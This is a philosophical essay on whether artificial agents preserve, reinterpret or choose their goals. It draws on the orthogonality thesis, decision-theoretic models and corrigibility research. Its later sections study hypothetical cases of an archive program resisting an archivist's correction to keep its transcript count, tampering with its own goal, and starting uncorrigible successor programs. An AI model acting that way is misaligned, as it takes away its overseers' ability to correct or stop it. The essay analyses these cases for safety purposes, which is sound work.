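Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about how many recordings it had transcribed. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the thesis to Hume's view of reason and concludes that designers must give a system good goals, because it won't acquire them just by becoming smarter.

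The orthogonality thesis concerns which machines are possible, not which ones people will build. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* contrasts the thesis with the claim that a machine built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as impractical theoretical models and as physical machines.

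A Kantian can accept this thesis. If intelligence is skill at predicting and planning, the thesis implies only that such skill doesn't guarantee good ends. The man who copies out telephone directories is a small example, since he plans his copying competently. There could still be a rational standard for ends that he and the machine both fail to meet, but a Kantian can't expect a machine to meet it merely because it plans well.

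Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals can "freely vary". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes this wording as ambiguous. For example, every combination might be possible at first, even if some would not last.

The usual argument that the ends given to an artificial agent would last is that the agent would preserve its own goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paperclip-making machine that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing the goals. Its present goal supplies that criterion, so it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it will normally keep the goal it has.

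Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test claims of this kind. He found that even if an agent's basic desires are selected at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards preserving them. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives an exception. Because other agents may respond to an agent's goals, the agent might do better by changing them so that it always honours contracts.

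### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that means-rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality. But on their view, an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because once the goal is abandoned, means-rationality no longer requires the agent to pursue it.

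In an online discussion of the paper, a critic adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer has the goal.

The critic thinks Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal of a blue wall and rejects something she knows is necessary for it. It doesn't matter that the wall only goes unfinished later, because means-irrationality consists in not taking the means, not in failing to achieve the end. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection and accept that depriving oneself of means one will need is normally irrational, but they make an exception when the means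 is the goal itself.

Marian keeps her goal all day but declines to press the button, which violates Broome's wide-scope requirement. She could satisfy the requirement by dropping the goal immediately. So the critic seems right about Marian, but Southan and his colleagues are right that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from dropping a goal.

We can't predict from this permission what a machine would do. If a program's present goal determines all its choices, nothing in the program will lead it to drop that goal for no further purpose. Southan grants in the discussion that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He also allows that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons. He claims only that instrumental rationality by itself doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

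Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use a mathematical model to study agents that can rewrite their own utility functions, which assign a value to each outcome. They conclude that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of rewriting itself and evaluates the future by its *current* utility function.

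Suppose the archive's program can transcribe 30 recordings a night for the next ten nights. It could also rewrite its goal tonight, so that from tomorrow it aims only to leave the computers idle.

- If it looks ahead and counts transcripts, keeping the goal scores 300 and rewriting it scores 30, so it keeps the goal.
- If it looks ahead but scores each night by whatever goal it will have then, rewriting looks attractive, because it would achieve the new goal perfectly every night.
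- If it considers only tonight, both options give 30 transcripts, and it may rewrite its goal because nothing counts against doing so.

All three programs might be equally good at arithmetic and at finding means. Whether a machine's end stays fixed therefore depends on how it evaluates the future, and its intelligence alone does not determine how it does that.

### Could a machine come to reject its end?

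Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the case for goal preservation the "finality argument" and thinks it wrongly separates an agent's goal from its understanding of the world. The two are separate in a self-driving car, which learns nothing beyond road traffic. But a general intelligence would come to understand the whole world, including itself, and Totschnig argues that this could change what its goal means and whether it considers the goal valid.

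His argument about meaning starts from a question he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen. If a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up all the paper, and all the people, in making them, does a piece of bent wire still count as a paperclip? A machine that concluded it didn't would stop well before it had converted the universe into wire.

A technical definition wouldn't remove the difficulty, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone today received an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released, she would have to either drop the task or guess what the writers would have wanted had they known that phlogiston doesn't exist. Designers can't foresee how a machine will settle such questions, and Totschnig regards the machine's reinterpretation of its goal as autonomy for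 all practical purposes.

He is right about the unpredictability, but reinterpreting an end doesn't mean rejecting it, just as Mara doesn't give up the piano when she decides that for her it means playing duets. The machine might also decide that bent wire does count.

Totschnig goes further in his argument about validity. He holds that a general intelligence would know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that were valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or a subject's own will, but he argues that on each of these views we should expect the machine to change its original goal. People sometimes do the same, as when someone leaves a political cause to devote herself to her family. His opponents attribute such changes to the way evolution left the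 human mind muddled, but he thinks people also change goals because they come to see the source of value differently.

However, a machine could understand that people justify their goals by appealing to values and still never apply this standard to its own goal. Hume's followers would say that knowing the standard motivates only an agent that already cares about meeting it. To answer them, Totschnig needs the claim that Reath left unproven, that every rational agent must care about the worth of its ends.

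Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2022) criticizes Totschnig for still projecting human self-images onto AI. Totschnig makes the opposite criticism of his opponents, who he thinks model future minds on today's machines.

Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip machine, which he presents as good news, and that we can't hope for a superhuman servant under our control, which he presents as bad news. He supports the second claim better. Even if a machine did revise its goal, he gives no reason to expect that the new one would be safer for people, and he asks how confident we can be that it would include respect for them.

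### A rule that selects ends

Designers could build a machine that regularly selects new ends, rather than wait for one to revise the end it has. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes a rule for selecting them. The rule builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that earn more of them. Designers usually decide what earns a reward, but Gershman's agent selects its own goal and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches that goal and 0 otherwise.

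The value of a goal, V, is the total reward the agent can expect from pursuing it, with later rewards counting for less. The agent also has a current estimate of this value, V̂. At each step it compares its estimate with what happens:

prediction error = reward received + discounted estimate for the new situation − estimate for the old situation.

The error is positive when things go better than the agent expected. Gershman's rule scores each goal by the sum of the prediction errors that pursuing it would bring, again discounting later ones. Every estimate after the first enters this sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave

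U = V − V̂.

This assumes that the estimates stay fixed while the agent calculates. The agent thus favours goals that will turn out better than it currently expects. Gershman also gives a mixed form, in which a number α between 0 and 1 determines how much the value itself counts:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂.

Suppose the archive's program has three possible goals: transcribing clear recordings (A), recordings in the local dialect (B), and blank tapes (C). It already does A well, would do B fairly well, and can't do C at all. It predicts its performance correctly for A and C, but expects to do badly at B.

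| Goal | V | V̂ | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear recordings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| B: dialect recordings | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| C: blank tapes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program takes up the dialect recordings (B) at α = 0 and keeps to the clear ones (A) at α = 0.8, with the switch at about α = 0.57. Once it has learned the dialect, its estimate for B rises to 0.6. At α = 0, every goal then scores zero and the program has to look for a new one. At any higher α, it returns to A.

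To give B a score of 0.4, the program must predict that B's value is 0.6 while its estimate is still 0.2. If it can predict that, it is unclear why it hasn't corrected the estimate. Gershman accepts that the agent has to anticipate which goals will surprise it favourably. The agent might do this with a separate forecast, perhaps based on how quickly it improved at similar tasks. But he offers no implemented algorithm, and he leaves open how well the rule would work with a vast number of possible goals.

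The rule has some support as a description of what attracts people. Gershman cites studies in which people soon got used to good fortune, preferred payments that rose over time even when the total was lower, and chose tasks at which they were improving. He connects this with Hume and observes that people pursue even arbitrary goals efficiently once they have them, as children do at play. One of his examples is a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

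In Reath's terms, the rule covers only the stage at which an activity attracts someone. It has no step at which the agent states and examines its reasons, considers other people's judgements, or asks what kind of agent it would become by pursuing the goal. At α = 0, the rule gives no weight to stability over time, since a goal loses its appeal as soon as the agent can predict how pursuing it will go. Kate would have to leave surgery once she could predict how her operations would go. The man with the directories would have to stop copying, but only because copying is predictable. A plan to humiliate a rival would score well if it was likely to go better than expected.

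Gershman's agent does have something like commitment. It alternates between selecting a goal and pursuing it, so it doesn't reconsider its choice at every step. Gershman admits that such an agent may persist with unpromising goals, but thinks this can be useful when many goals compete for its attention or rewards are rare.

He lists five criteria for a good rule. It should lead the agent to cover many goals and to expand that range efficiently. It should also reuse calculations the agent already makes, resist self-deception and not depend on the details of how designers represent the agent's situation. None of these criteria concerns whether a goal is worth achieving or would harm anyone. Breaking into a bank's computers might also score 0.4 if the program could do it more easily than it expected.

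### A procedure for deliberating

A deliberative procedure could include the missing steps, and computer scientists have formalised a few of them. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that begins with a ranked list of acceptable outcomes and then filters it. In the paper's example, Alice would most like to visit John on Saturday. Her second choice is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home.

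1. All three outcomes are acceptable to her, so they count as desires.
2. Visiting John is her goal because it comes first on the list.
3. If she believes that John is away, she forms the intention to visit her parents instead.
4. If John is at home but the law forbids visits, her goal again gives way to visiting her parents, which Governatori and colleagues call a social intention because it violates no norm.

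A computer can do this quickly, since the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. But the procedure takes Alice's preferences as given, as rational choice theory does, and does not cover why she ranks John above her parents or whether she should.

A program might also discover an end in its own behaviour, much as the Sunday walker did. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes software that starts with no representation of its goals, observes its own actions and infers which goals would explain them. It can then use those goals to interpret what happens to it. It does not evaluate whether the goals are good, so on Reath's account it has not yet affirmed them.

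To follow Hill and Reath more closely, the archive's designers would have the program test each project against the same constraints Mara used, consulting the archivists as she consulted her friends. They would still have to decide what initially attracts it. Mara started from her own interests, but the program's attractions would come from its design and training. Without any starting attractions, the program would have nothing to deliberate about, so designers can't avoid giving an agent something like ends, even if they mainly want to give it a way of choosing them.

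The test of reflective satisfaction also would not protect anyone from an agent with bad starting points. If training had left a program steadily approving of something harmful, the program might pass the test, just as the proud safe-breaker might, so designers would have to build in moral limits separately.

### Predictability and correction

Giving a program a fixed end may not make its behavior predictable, because its designers may not know how it will pursue that end and may fail to give it the end they intended. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, claims that superintelligent machines built with current methods could end up with an enormous variety of final goals that researchers would find hard to predict or shape.

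A bad end can also give an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the archive's program counts transcripts without checking for repeats, so it transcribes the same short recording 10,000 times. If it evaluates the future by its present goal, it has an incentive to prevent an archivist from stopping it, because stopping would lower the count. A program that followed Gershman's rule would eventually move on because the recording no longer surprised it, without having found the mistake. A program that deliberated could find the mistake if its standards were sound.

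Another possibility is to let the program keep its end until somebody else changes it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that allow such updates. Roughly, a goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to resist them. A corrigible goal is recursively corrigible if any agents it gives the first agent an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without this second condition, the archive's program might accept correction itself but start another program that didn't.

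The paper also considers the opposite danger, that an agent has an incentive to change its own goal. Suppose that, judged by its present goal, the program would score 0.5 if it kept that goal and 0.9 if it became the kind of agent that other archives trusted with their recordings. The test lowers the 0.9 to 0.5. If this changes which action is best, the original goal gave the program an incentive to tamper with that goal.

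*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in a related argument about self-preservation. Even if staying in operation serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve the agent's goals as a whole. The same is true of preserving a goal. If the archive's program has both the end of transcribing recordings and the end of leaving the choice of work to the archivist, resisting her would serve the first end but defeat the second. But if the second end counted for little beside another million transcripts, the program would still have reason to resist.

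A program's freedom should therefore depend on how much harm its mistakes could do. If it can only choose which tapes to transcribe, Gershman's rule is safe enough, since the worst result is a wasted night. If it can also spend money, contact people or alter its own code, it needs firm limits on the ends it may adopt and somebody else with the power to change them. Reath's procedure allows Mara to decide, after due thought, that her friends are missing something. An artificial agent should not have that freedom while nobody can tell how well it deliberates, because a system with steady, coherent and bad ends could pass every test it applied to itself.
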